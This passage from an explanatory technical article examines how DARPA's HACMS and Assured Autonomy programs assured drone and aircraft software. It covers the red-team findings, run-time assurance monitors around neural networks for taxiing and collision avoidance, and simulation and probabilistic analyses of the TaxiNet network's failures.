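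That defence is fair for the tools, but it leaves a large gap in the argument that the vehicles were secure. The quadcopter is guaranteed to drop unauthenticated messages only if its encryption is sound and its key is secret. Much of the program's security work therefore excluded an assumption that one of its main security claims depended on. Without a public list of the weaknesses, outsiders cannot tell whether an attacker could have used them to take control of a vehicle, or only to read its messages or interrupt its service.

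Non-expert users could misuse the toolchain because they could not always tell what a tool had been designed and verified to do. As a result, they might believe their system was better protected than it was. Draper Laboratory gives no public example, but an engineer could assume that Ivory's memory safety extends to a C library that the program calls.

This kind of mistake is especially serious in a compositional argument because AGREE would still use the missing guarantee to prove claims about the whole vehicle.

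Draper Laboratory recommended applying formal guarantees to every component that critical functions depend on, and warned that a vehicle might otherwise remain highly vulnerable to easy attacks. It also called for work on communications security and for ways to help non-experts check that a formal guarantee captures the property they want.

### Can the different accounts all be true?

Other participants described the results in stronger terms. Cofer and colleagues write that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered portions of either aircraft. DARPA's case study says the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award* calls the quadcopter's flight controller "hack-proof".

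The difference is partly one of scope. The statement from Cofer and colleagues covers only the two aircraft, so the crash of a ground vehicle does not contradict it. The statement also excludes the software that the team did not replace, which on the Little Bird included the camera software and VxWorks.

This explanation fits the quadcopter less well. Cofer and colleagues say that by Phase 3 the new technologies made up all of its software, so any weakness in its communications would have been in a re-engineered portion. Draper Laboratory reports weaknesses in the "newly implemented" final vehicles but does not say which vehicles had them. If the quadcopter was one of them, the two accounts agree only if Cofer and colleagues did not count out-of-scope problems.

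The geofence violation is even more awkward, because Draper Laboratory explicitly says it occurred on an air vehicle, and both aircraft received their high-assurance geofences during HACMS. Perhaps Cofer and colleagues did not consider it an exploitable vulnerability, since the mistake was in the specification and the code may have followed it correctly. That distinction is reasonable for assessing a programming language, but it would matter much less to someone responsible for keeping an aircraft out of an airport's approach path.

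Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team's praise for the vehicles and its finding about memory and isolation, but omit the discussion of remaining challenges that immediately follows in Draper Laboratory's report. Someone who read only their article would not learn about the geofence or the communications weaknesses.

DARPA's statement is true in that nobody is publicly known to have escaped from the camera partition and taken over the Little Bird or the final quadcopter. It is misleading about HACMS vehicles in general, because the Red Team could make one of them crash. The term "hack-proof" overstates the evidence and conflicts with the Air Team's own assumption that a stolen user identity would be enough to destroy the drone.

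### What a failed attack says about a proof

The baseline tests make the later failures more informative. A team may fail to break into a vehicle because it lacks skill or time, but this team had broken into every original vehicle under similar rules, including the Little Bird within an hour. Its failure to get out of the Linux partition in six weeks is therefore good evidence that the redesign made a large difference.

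The Red Team's tests also covered links in the assurance argument that the proofs did not. The team attacked the software that Trusted Build had produced, along with the kernel and drivers installed on each aircraft. If a configuration error had given the camera software access to the wrong memory, the team might have found it. The tests are especially useful for the Little Bird because the seL4 proofs may not have covered its processor.

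Six weeks without a successful attack does not prove that none is possible, and it gives no reliable estimate of how likely the next attacker is to succeed. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails at random by testing many copies, but Fisher and colleagues point out that an informed attacker can deliberately drive a system into its failure modes. A new attack may work every time, even after hundreds of others have failed.

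The successful attacks on the final vehicles don't refute any theorem, because the problems with braking, the geofence and communications involved things the theorems assumed or did not cover.

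## Run-time monitors around neural networks on aircraft

The HACMS teams could write down their specifications, although they got some of them wrong. Writing a specification is mostly impossible for a neural network that steers by camera. Boeing brought such a network to Assured Autonomy as part of an experimental system for taxiing aircraft.

The network's task is to track the centreline of a runway, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, a study that looked for failures in the system and retrained the network. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A simple conventional controller then steers to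 bring both errors back to zero. A typical controller of this kind uses a formula such as:

steering = −(k₁ × cross-track error + k₂ × heading error)

Here k₁ and k₂ are fixed numbers, and positive values mean "to the right". If the aircraft is 3 m to the right of the centreline, the formula steers it left. But if the network wrongly estimates that it is 3 m to the left, the formula steers it further right, towards the grass. Engineers know how to analyse the controller, so the network is the hard part of the safety argument.

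### Why nobody could prove the network's contract

A leaf contract for the network might assume that the image shows a runway in daylight, and guarantee that the estimated cross-track error is within 1 m of the true error. A solver would have to apply this contract to pixel values, but nobody can state in logic which grids of them show a runway. Such a definition would have to cover wet asphalt, tyre marks across the paint and the shadow of a hangar.

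The usual evidence for flight software doesn't fill the gap. DO-178C, the main standard for such software, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. Engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests execute. Suppose an autopilot contains a line that shuts off the engine above a certain speed, and no requirement calls for it. The tests will probably never execute that line, so the measurement will show it as untested, and someone will have to justify or remove it.

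Darren Cofer, who had worked on the HACMS aircraft, led the Assured Autonomy team at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins. In his slides *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), he explains that engineers cannot trace anything in a network's source code to a requirement. The code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the network's response to an image depends on millions of trained values. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), he adds that 100% code coverage means little for a network because tests reach it so easily. One image may execute nearly all the code without showing how the network will respond to the next image.

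Unintended behaviour in ordinary software has an identifiable source, such as a particular line of code. Cofer explains in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that in a neural network it may come from the training data instead. An input unlike any in training can produce an unfamiliar pattern of activity inside the network, which can lead to a dangerous output.

### The ASTM F3269 architecture

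The Collins team worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. Some of the partners' work was on verifying networks directly, but for the taxiing demonstration the team accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and tried to keep such behavior from endangering the aircraft.

Its method was run-time assurance, in which monitors hand control from an untrusted component to a simpler, trusted one when they detect danger. In 2017, ASTM International published F3269, a standard for using this method on unmanned aircraft. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes the revision of the standard that they were then working on. It traces the idea to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture and to the computer scientist Lui Sha's later slogan, "using simplicity to control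 complexity".

The revised standard divides the system into five parts:

- The complex function is the untrusted component, such as a neural network.
- The input manager checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour by the complex function or by the aircraft as a whole.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, perhaps with worse performance.
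- The switch determines which function's output takes effect.

Using an untrusted component does not lower the standard of evidence for the others. If the network's job would normally require the highest level of assurance, the four other parts must meet that level instead.

Monitors and recovery functions also have to cover every situation in which the network operates. In each situation, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery, and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If the only monitor needs daylight and the only recovery function needs a dry runway, the network may operate only on dry runways in daylight. The developers can accept this restriction or add monitors and recovery functions that allow the network to operate in more conditions.

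As with a geofence, the monitors must respond before the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe region. Nagarajan and colleagues also warn about "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth because the aircraft is close to the threshold.

The design is also commercially attractive because the trusted parts don't depend on how the network works, so a manufacturer could improve the network without certifying the whole aircraft again. Cofer describes this as a goal of the standard, which would need the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about the networks themselves.

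### Four monitors and three commands

A monitor can check a network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole vehicle. For taxiing, the Collins team mainly monitored the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Three monitors estimated the cross-track error without using the network, and a fourth compared the network's input with its training data.

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
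|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time to estimate its position | by default |
| Computer vision | finds the painted centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and to correct the GPS monitor's position |
| Inertial | adds up measured acceleration over time to estimate position | when both of the others are unavailable |
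| Confidence | checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | to let the aircraft resume after it has slowed or stopped |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. If a sensor reads the sideways acceleration 0.01 m/s² too high, the position error after t seconds is 0.01t²/2, which is 0.5 m after 10 seconds but 18 m after a minute. An error in velocity makes the position error grow only in proportion to time, and the vision monitor can correct it whenever the centreline is visible. The inertial monitor is therefore useful for short gaps in the other monitors' estimates, starting from the best recent one.

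A component called the monitor selector continually picks the monitor with the highest estimated confidence. Another, the contingency manager, combines that monitor's estimate with data on the runway and the brakes. It then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Under NORMAL, the network's estimates guide the aircraft at its usual speed.

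A simplified version of the check shows why SLOW is useful. The aircraft can stop within its limits if:

e + u + s × sin(h) < w

Here e is the estimated cross-track error, u is the monitor's uncertainty, s is the stopping distance, h is the heading error and w is the largest permitted deviation. Suppose an aircraft is 4 m from the centreline and pointing 5 degrees away from it, with an uncertainty of 2 m and a limit of 8 m. At 10 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s², the aircraft needs 25 m to stop and drifts another 2.2 m sideways. The error, uncertainty and drift add up to 8.2 m, which exceeds the limit. At 5 m/s it needs 6.25 m to stop and drifts about 0.5 m, so the total falls to 6.5 m.

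Slowing down early enough can thus make a full stop unnecessary. It also gives the network more images to improve its estimate with, and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. If the uncertainty in the example had been 1 m instead of 2 m, the aircraft could have continued at full speed, so a more accurate monitor improves performance as well as safety.

### What the proof covers

The team generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code was correct. These components suited this approach because engineers can fully specify what they do as rules about numbers and commands. The monitors used conventional algorithms that Cofer describes as "verified (or verifiable)", so it is unclear how many had been verified.

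Collins also reused the HACMS tools, modelling the architecture in AADL, checking its contracts with AGREE and generating an assurance case with Resolute. In the assurance case, the team argued that the monitors were diverse, that the synthesised components were correct and that the fallback did not stop the aircraft unnecessarily. The team could export this argument to AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for assurance cases.

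In a compositional argument of this kind, the network's guarantee can be empty, like that of the camera software on the Little Bird. The reason is different, though. seL4 gave the camera software no way to command the helicopter, whereas the taxiing network influences the steering all the time. The argument for the taxiing system needs guarantees from the other components that limit how far a bad estimate can take the aircraft. In simplified form:

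- The true cross-track error is within the stated uncertainty of the selected monitor's estimate.
- The contingency manager orders the aircraft to slow or stop while there is still enough room.
- The aircraft obeys, and its brakes work at least as well as the calculation assumes.

If all of these conditions hold, the aircraft stays on the runway whatever the network reports. The synthesis proof supports the second, but the others depend on sensors, brakes and the ground. The argument therefore assumes that the monitors detect trouble in time, that the fallback is safe from every state in which it takes over, and that the monitors do not fail together with the network.

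As on the LandShark, detection in time depends on delays as well as accuracy.

Stopping is a good fallback for most taxiing, but a stationary aircraft on a runway may block one that is landing. Cofer lists another problem for the program, deciding whether to abandon a take-off. The fallback there is even less obvious, because beyond a certain speed an aircraft that braked would run off the end of the runway.

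Monitors protect an aircraft less if they tend to fail on the same runs as the network. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one taxi run in 1,000, and the monitors also fail on one run in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on one run in a million. But if fog causes every failure of both, they happen together on one run in 1,000, and the monitors add nothing. Using GPS and inertial sensors alongside a camera makes joint failures much less likely. A vision monitor adds less protection, because glare or worn paint can mislead it as well as the network. GPS can also be fooled, as when the LandShark ran over a cone after receiving a false signal.

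Even if the monitors can estimate the aircraft's position, the aircraft still needs the network, partly because checking requires less precision than steering. A monitor with an error of 2 m may be good enough to keep an aircraft on a wide runway, but a controller that relied on it could let the aircraft wander by 2 m. Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can always define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for position on a runway, because other sensors measure nearly the same thing, but GPS could not check a network whose job was to recognise a person on the runway.

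### The taxiing demonstrations

To test the design, the Collins team deliberately gave the system badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., when the light and shadows were different. They trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Videos on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal compare the defective system with and without monitoring. When the monitors were on, they intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

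The defect was realistic, since gaps in training data are a main cause of network errors. It was also fairly easy for the monitors to handle, because afternoon shadows do not affect GPS or inertial sensors. The test therefore shows that the switching works when only the network fails. A test in which the same conditions degraded both the network and the selected monitor would have been a better check of the weakest assumption in the proof.

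The team's claims about the demonstration vary in strength. The abstract of Cofer's 2020 talk states that it shows the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) more cautiously describes a demonstration of how several technologies "could be used to ensure safe operation". The second description fits the evidence better, since the demonstration consisted of a handful of runs.

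Other teams worked on the taxiing problem. DARPA reported in January 2020 that researchers from Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT had tested their tools with Boeing in a simulator and on a small aircraft. One of the new methods was an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects an unusual input and selects a safe response.

During the live exercise, the assurance software detected an obstacle and routed the aircraft around it. When the camera image became noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Justifying a stop requires evidence that the brakes work and the stopping place is safe, while justifying a detour also requires evidence that the software can locate the obstacle and determine that the new route is clear.

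DARPA wrote that the technologies were capable of "provably enhancing" safety, but its account doesn't include the number of trials, false alarms or missed obstacles. Neema, the program manager, said important work remained before the technologies would be ready to deploy in the real world. For the second phase, he wanted them to cover more hazards and cope better with changes in the environment.

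### A network that plans around other aircraft

The second phase moved from the ground to the air. Boeing trained a network to steer an aircraft around another one, called the intruder, and then back to its original route. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) acknowledges DARPA funding but doesn't name a program. Cofer's slides list collision avoidance as a challenge for Phase 2 of Assured Autonomy.

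The researchers trained the network in a simplified two-dimensional simulation using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The network earned 100 points for avoiding the intruder and returning to its route. It lost 10 points if it kept its distance but did not return to its route, and 100 if it came within 1,000 m of the intruder. Training took about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying.

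The team limited the simulated aircraft to turns of 3 degrees per second. The real aircraft, a Cessna 208 Caravan, can turn at up to 5, so a manoeuvre that works in the simulation should be within its abilities. But the simulation also assumed a single intruder that never changes course in response and whose position and speed are known perfectly. Unlike the lower turn rate, none of these assumptions makes the problem harder than real air traffic.

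When the researchers connected the network directly to the aircraft's controls in simulation, control was unreliable and tended to oscillate. They instead ran the network repeatedly inside the simplified simulation and recorded the path it produced as 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart, which the existing autopilot could follow. Producing a complete plan took less than 60 milliseconds.

This arrangement makes run-time assurance much easier because software can inspect the plan before the aircraft begins to follow it, rather than waiting for dangerous steering to show up in the aircraft's motion. The check is mostly geometry, but it has to include the paths between waypoints. Suppose two aircraft approach each other on parallel lines 900 m apart, starting 6,000 m apart along those lines and closing at 120 m/s. At their first waypoints, after 40 seconds, they are still 1,200 m apart along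 the lines, so the distance between them is √(1,200² + 900²) = 1,500 m. At their next waypoints, after 60 seconds, they have passed each other and are again 1,500 m apart. A check of the waypoints alone would miss that they were only 900 m apart at 50 seconds.

In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the neural network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most failures, the intruder started so close that a conflict was probably unavoidable. Osipychev and colleagues still considered the failure rate too high for the network to work without an added safety layer.

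### Searching the network for unsafe turns

Unlike the taxiing network, this one takes in a few numbers with clear meanings, such as the distance and direction of the intruder, which makes it possible to write down some of the properties it should have. Cofer describes how he, Cong Liu and Osipychev checked a version of it with Marabou, an automatic solver for neural networks.

The analysed network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and controlled only the aircraft's direction. Each hidden neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. If we know which neurons output zero, we can write the network up to its final step as a set of linear equations. With 128 hidden neurons there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, too many to try one by one, but Marabou can rule out large groups at once. It either finds an input that violates the stated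 property or proves that there is none.

The researchers wanted to know whether the aircraft could come closer to the intruder than the minimum distance, 2,000 m for this network. Answering this for a whole flight would require analysing the closed loop, in which each turn the aircraft makes changes what the network receives next. No general method can settle that question for every system of this kind, so they analysed a single second of flight, beginning exactly at the minimum distance.

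If both aircraft fly at the same speed, the condition is simple. Let ψ be the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and let τ be the angle through which the aircraft turns in that second, with right turns positive. For an intruder on the right, the distance shrinks if:

τ > ψ

Suppose the intruder is on the right and heading 2 degrees further right than the aircraft, so the two are slowly separating. They keep separating if the aircraft turns right by 1 degree, but if it turns right by 3 degrees, it points across the intruder's path and the distance starts to shrink. Since the aircraft cannot turn by more than 3 degrees in a second, the network's choice matters only when ψ is between −3 and 3 degrees. The search covered only those cases, so the network could have avoided every violation found.

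Marabou found violations for every intruder direction sampled. Cofer summarises the problem as the aircraft failing to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. The result shows that the network cannot be relied on to respond correctly in these situations, though not that an ordinary encounter would lead to one.

The researchers also described six typical encounters and the response they expected in each, such as turning to avoid a head-on collision or staying on course when the intruder is far away. The network met their expectations in only one. When the aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart, it always turned away from the intruder.

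Another test checked whether small input errors could reverse a turn. At one of five chosen points, changing the inputs by up to 0.02 on their normalised scale (3.6 degrees for an angle) could switch a sharp left to a right. Sensor noise of that size might make the aircraft swing from side to side instead of holding a turn.

The researchers blame the training, which rarely produced encounters at the minimum distance. A network that learns to stay away from other aircraft may get little practice at recovering once it is too close. They suggest starting some training runs in the situations that Marabou found, or directly teaching the network the correct turns for them.

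These results cannot be compared directly with the 98% success rate, because Osipychev and colleagues describe a larger network with a different minimum distance. But as with the simulated highway car, the solver found failures that random test runs could easily miss.

### The flight test

In 2021, the team flew the system near Moses Lake, Washington, with a second aircraft acting as the intruder. The intruder broadcast its position by radio, and an alert started the avoidance process. Cofer's diagram of the system shows two planners working side by side, the neural network and a backup. The run-time assurance software then did the following:

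1. It predicted the intruder's path.
2. It predicted the aircraft's own path under the network's plan and under the backup plan.
3. It assessed whether each path would stay well clear of the intruder.
4. It selected a plan and passed the choice to the software that commanded the aircraft.

A backup planner was necessary because an aircraft in flight cannot stop. This fallback is more demanding than the one for taxiing because the backup plan has to be safe from wherever the aircraft is when the alert arrives, and the intruder may already be too close for any plan to work.

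The design protects well against an odd decision by the network, since a plan that leads towards the intruder should fail the check whatever caused it. It protects less well against bad information, because in Cofer's diagram both planners and the prediction of the intruder's path rely on the intruder's reported position. If the report is wrong by 2 km, the network, the backup and the check can all be wrong in the same way. The prediction also fails if the intruder turns unexpectedly.

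According to Cofer, run-time assurance guaranteed the absence of unintended behaviour in the collision-avoidance system during the flight demonstration. This can only refer to the system as a whole, because Marabou found plenty of unintended behaviour in the network. The guarantee also depends on the predictions and the backup plan. Neither Cofer nor Osipychev and colleagues report how many encounters were flown or how often the software rejected the network's plan. Without those figures, the flight is good evidence that the parts work together on a real aircraft, but weak evidence about how reliably they prevent collisions.

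Later demonstrations of the same approach included other aircraft, a moving storm cell, and a network that the team had deliberately made defective. The team also had the system replan during an encounter so that the safety check could look further ahead.

### False alarms

A monitor that always ordered HALT would keep an aircraft on the runway but make it useless. Less extreme versions of this problem are a serious objection to run-time assurance. If the monitor takes over too readily, the aircraft mostly performs only as well as its fallback, and the operator gets little use out of the neural network it paid for.

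False alarms can outnumber real ones when dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on one taxi run in 1,000, and the monitor catches it but also stops the aircraft needlessly on 1% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs there will be about 11 stops, of which 10 are unnecessary. Pilots or controllers may then start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

The Collins team made avoiding unnecessary stops one of its two main goals. The SLOW command, the choice between several monitors and the confidence monitor's permission to resume all serve that goal. Choosing the most trustworthy monitor also keeps false alarms from adding up. If any of three independent monitors could stop the aircraft, and each raised a false alarm on 1% of runs, the combined rate would be almost 3%. But a monitor wrongly rated as the most trustworthy can override two better ones. Cofer's slides don't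 report how often the taxiing system slowed or stopped unnecessarily, so we can't tell from them whether the design met this goal.

Evidence from other systems suggests that the objection is partly right. On the simulated highway car, the full check would have disabled the shield most of the time. But military aircraft already carry an automatic system that takes over only when a crash is close. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds before the system pulled it out of the dive. This system doesn't supervise a neural network, but it shows that a monitor can let a pilot maneuver aggressively and still intervene in time.

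Developers of these systems judge them partly by how often they intervene needlessly. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated both the "protection" and the "nuisance" of a version that NASA designed and tuned for a small civilian aircraft. Similar figures for the taxiing and collision-avoidance monitors would answer the objection far better than videos of successful interventions.

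The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the fallback. If the plan selector wrongly rejects the network's route around an intruder, the aircraft flies the backup route, which may be somewhat longer. An unnecessary stop on a busy runway could disrupt the whole airport.

Another option is to improve the rule that determines when to switch. Lazarus (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to make this decision, and it consistently outperformed a rule engineers wrote by hand. However, the switch is one of the parts that F3269 requires engineers to assure, so a learned switch would need the same kind of evidence that they could not produce for the original network.

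## What testing and modelling found in the taxiing network

The Collins team designed its monitors to keep the aircraft safe whatever the output of the taxiing network, TaxiNet. An operator would still want to know how often TaxiNet makes mistakes and in what conditions, because frequent mistakes will make the aircraft stop often.

Some studies of TaxiNet searched for counterexamples, some estimated the probability that the aircraft breaks a requirement, and some proved guarantees that hold within a model of the aircraft and its surroundings. Assured Autonomy helped fund a search for counterexamples and two studies that estimated confidence in the network. Most of the other work came later, some of it with Boeing's involvement. The studies' failure rates are not comparable because they used different versions of the network and different limits, from 1.5 to 10 m, on how far the aircraft could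 stray from the centreline.

### Searching a simulator for failures

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes how a team from two University of California campuses and Boeing tested an early version of TaxiNet. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used to train the network, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

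The researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for situations in which a simulated system breaks a stated requirement. VerifAI varies a few properties of the scene, such as the time of day, rather than individual pixels, and the X-Plane flight simulator draws the corresponding camera images. A failure therefore comes with a meaningful description, such as "3 p.m. under a clear sky".

The researchers described the scenes in Scenic, a language in which each program defines a probability distribution. Their runway program covered six quantities:

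| Quantity | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Time of day | any time from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., all equally likely |
| Rain | none in two-thirds of scenes, otherwise 25% to 100% |
| Clouds | any of six types, but only rain clouds when it rains |
| Sideways position | up to 8 m either side of the centreline |
| Position along the runway | anywhere in the first 2,000 m |
| Heading | up to 30 degrees either side of straight ahead |

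For each test, VerifAI picked a scene and the network steered the simulated aircraft for 30 seconds. Boeing's requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline throughout. Since many tests started further away than that, the team allowed 10 seconds to get there. With e(t) for the cross-track error at time t, the weaker requirement is:

for some t ≤ 10 s, |e(t′)| ≤ 1.5 m at every later time t′

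VerifAI also calculates a margin, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. Under Boeing's original requirement, a run in which the aircraft's largest deviation is 1.2 m has a margin of 0.3 m, and one in which it is 4 m has a margin of −2.5 m. A search algorithm can use the margin to tell a near miss from an easy success and try more scenes like the near miss. One such algorithm, cross-entropy sampling, gradually shifts its sampling distribution towards scenes that cause failures.

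Random testing was enough to find failures in the early version. In more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs, the aircraft met the weaker requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

### Why the network failed

The team plotted the margin against each quantity and found three main problems. The aircraft consistently failed to track the centreline in the early morning. It veered off about 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the painted markings. On clear afternoons, its performance varied irregularly.

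Dim light and missing markings explain the first two problems, but the afternoon images were bright and sharp. The researchers compared these images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and then moves across it. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. When the researchers repeated the tests with X-Plane's shadows switched off, the fluctuations disappeared. This is strong evidence that shadows were the cause, and it comes from an experiment that nobody could run on a real runway.

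They also reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the failures came from the network and not the steering controller.

Scenic programs can also generate training images. The team retrained the network in three ways, each time with the same number of images as Boeing had used:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
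|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| scenes spread evenly over the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| extra scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The intersection was harder to fix. The network retrained with the extra scenes still typically let the aircraft stray several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team added 20% more images to the training data of the network with an 82% success rate. Adding random scenes raised the rate to 85%, but adding only images of the intersection lowered it to 73%, so knowing exactly where a network fails can be of limited help in repairing it.

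Each counterexample proves that the simulated aircraft can fail, and applies to the real one if X-Plane draws light and shadow realistically enough. The percentages are estimates, and they depend far more on the choice of scenes than on chance, which could shift the 55.2% figure by about 1.5 points with 4,000 runs. An operator who taxied only in the late morning and always started on the centreline would probably see many fewer failures. The researchers call the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, but note that Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

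*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that the program partly funded, explains how the failures can also be used to train a monitor. Each training example pairs a short stretch of observations with what happened to the aircraft a few steps later, so that the monitor learns to warn early enough for a human to take over. The researchers suggest using observations such as the weather and time of day rather than camera images, which may be misleading just when the monitor is needed. The monitor can learn only about hazards included in the simulation, so if the Scenic program never puts a snowbank beside the runway, the training examples will not show how one affects the network.

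### From an error rate to a probability of leaving the taxiway

A simulator search covers only the runs someone tries. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead built a model small enough to analyse completely. They replaced the camera and network with a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true position and heading.

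The table came from 11,108 images with known answers, supplied by the team's industrial partner. The researchers divided the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into left, straight and right ranges. The aircraft was heading roughly straight in 7,035 images. The network classified 67.5% of these correctly, but 30.4% as "left" and 2.1% as "right".

The table and simple models of the controller and the aircraft together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. A program called PRISM can calculate the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 m from the centreline or turns by more than 35 degrees. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The size of the network doesn't affect the calculation, because the model includes only the network's outputs.

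The published table is detailed enough to follow one route by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. It needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway, and the likeliest way is to the right:

| Step | True position and heading | Wrong command | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre, straight | turn right | 0.266 |
| 2 | right of centre, pointing right | keep straight on | 0.199 |
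| 3 | far right, pointing right | keep straight on | 0.172 |

The controller makes the mistake in step 1 if the network reports that the aircraft is centred but pointing left (0.842 × 0.304), or that it is left of centre and not pointing right (0.010 × 0.979). These add up to 0.266. The probability of all three mistakes is:

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.0091

The aircraft leaves the taxiway on the right within three steps in about one run in 110. The corresponding figure for the left is about one in 18,000, because the network is much better at recognising that the aircraft points left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain this difference. PRISM calculates this probability for every route and adds up the results.

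The arithmetic is exact, but the result is an estimate because its inputs are measured error rates. The team tried to allow for this by calculating confidence intervals, which was feasible only for very short runs. The team also left out errors that never occurred in the test images. For example, the network never reported "right" in the 2,101 images where the aircraft pointed left, but the true rate of that error could still be as high as about 0.14%, at the 95% confidence level.

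### Errors that last for more than one frame

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the network's errors are independent from one step to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption, but it doesn't suit a camera on a moving aircraft, because a shadow that confuses the network in one image will usually still be there in the next.

Suppose that bad light lasts for the whole run in 17.2% of runs and always causes all three mistakes. The error rates on the test images could stay the same, with the additional mistakes in steps 1 and 2 occurring on other runs. But the aircraft would leave the taxiway in 17.2% of runs instead of 0.9%, or 19 times as often. The table cannot be used to tell these cases apart, because it records errors on single images and not which errors occur together.

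The same problem affects a safeguard the team added to the model. The safeguard checks for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops retrying after ten failures in a row. In the test data, 82.1% of images passed, and the network was more accurate on those. The safeguard lowers the probability of the three-step route from 0.9% to about 0.4%.

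If each image fails independently, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. The team took this low probability of giving up as a sign that the mechanism works well. In fog, however, if the first image fails, the next nine may well fail too.

Two years later, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, removed part of the problem by using separate tables for bright and dark images. The network judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers then calculated the highest probability of an unsafe position or heading over 40 steps, for an aircraft at least 90% likely to start centred and straight:

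| Lighting | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
| bright throughout | 3.0% |
| bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark throughout | 55.1% |
| chosen at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single table for all images. Its failure rate of 30.7% is reasonable as an average, but it is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images were dark, and a mixture of all-bright and all-dark runs in that proportion would fail about 33% of the time.

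Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining stretches of taxiing, similar to the rule for combining contracts. Suppose the aircraft starts a stretch in a good enough state, has an error probability of at most ε, and, if no error occurs, ends in a good enough state for the next stretch. Then the error probability over k stretches is at most:

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In bright light with ε = 0.01, ten stretches give a limit of 9.6%. For an arbitrary mixture of bright and dark, the researchers proved the rule's conditions for ε = 0.306. Five stretches then give a limit of 84%, which is valid but of little use to an operator. The researchers advise taking the probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model is highly simplified. They still treat errors within each kind of lighting as independent, so the model does not account for a shadow that stays in view.

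A table may also be wrong for a new airport. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this problem for vision-based systems in general. Its models use ranges of probabilities instead of single values, and a separate step checks whether a model fits the place where the system will operate.

### Proofs with an artificial camera

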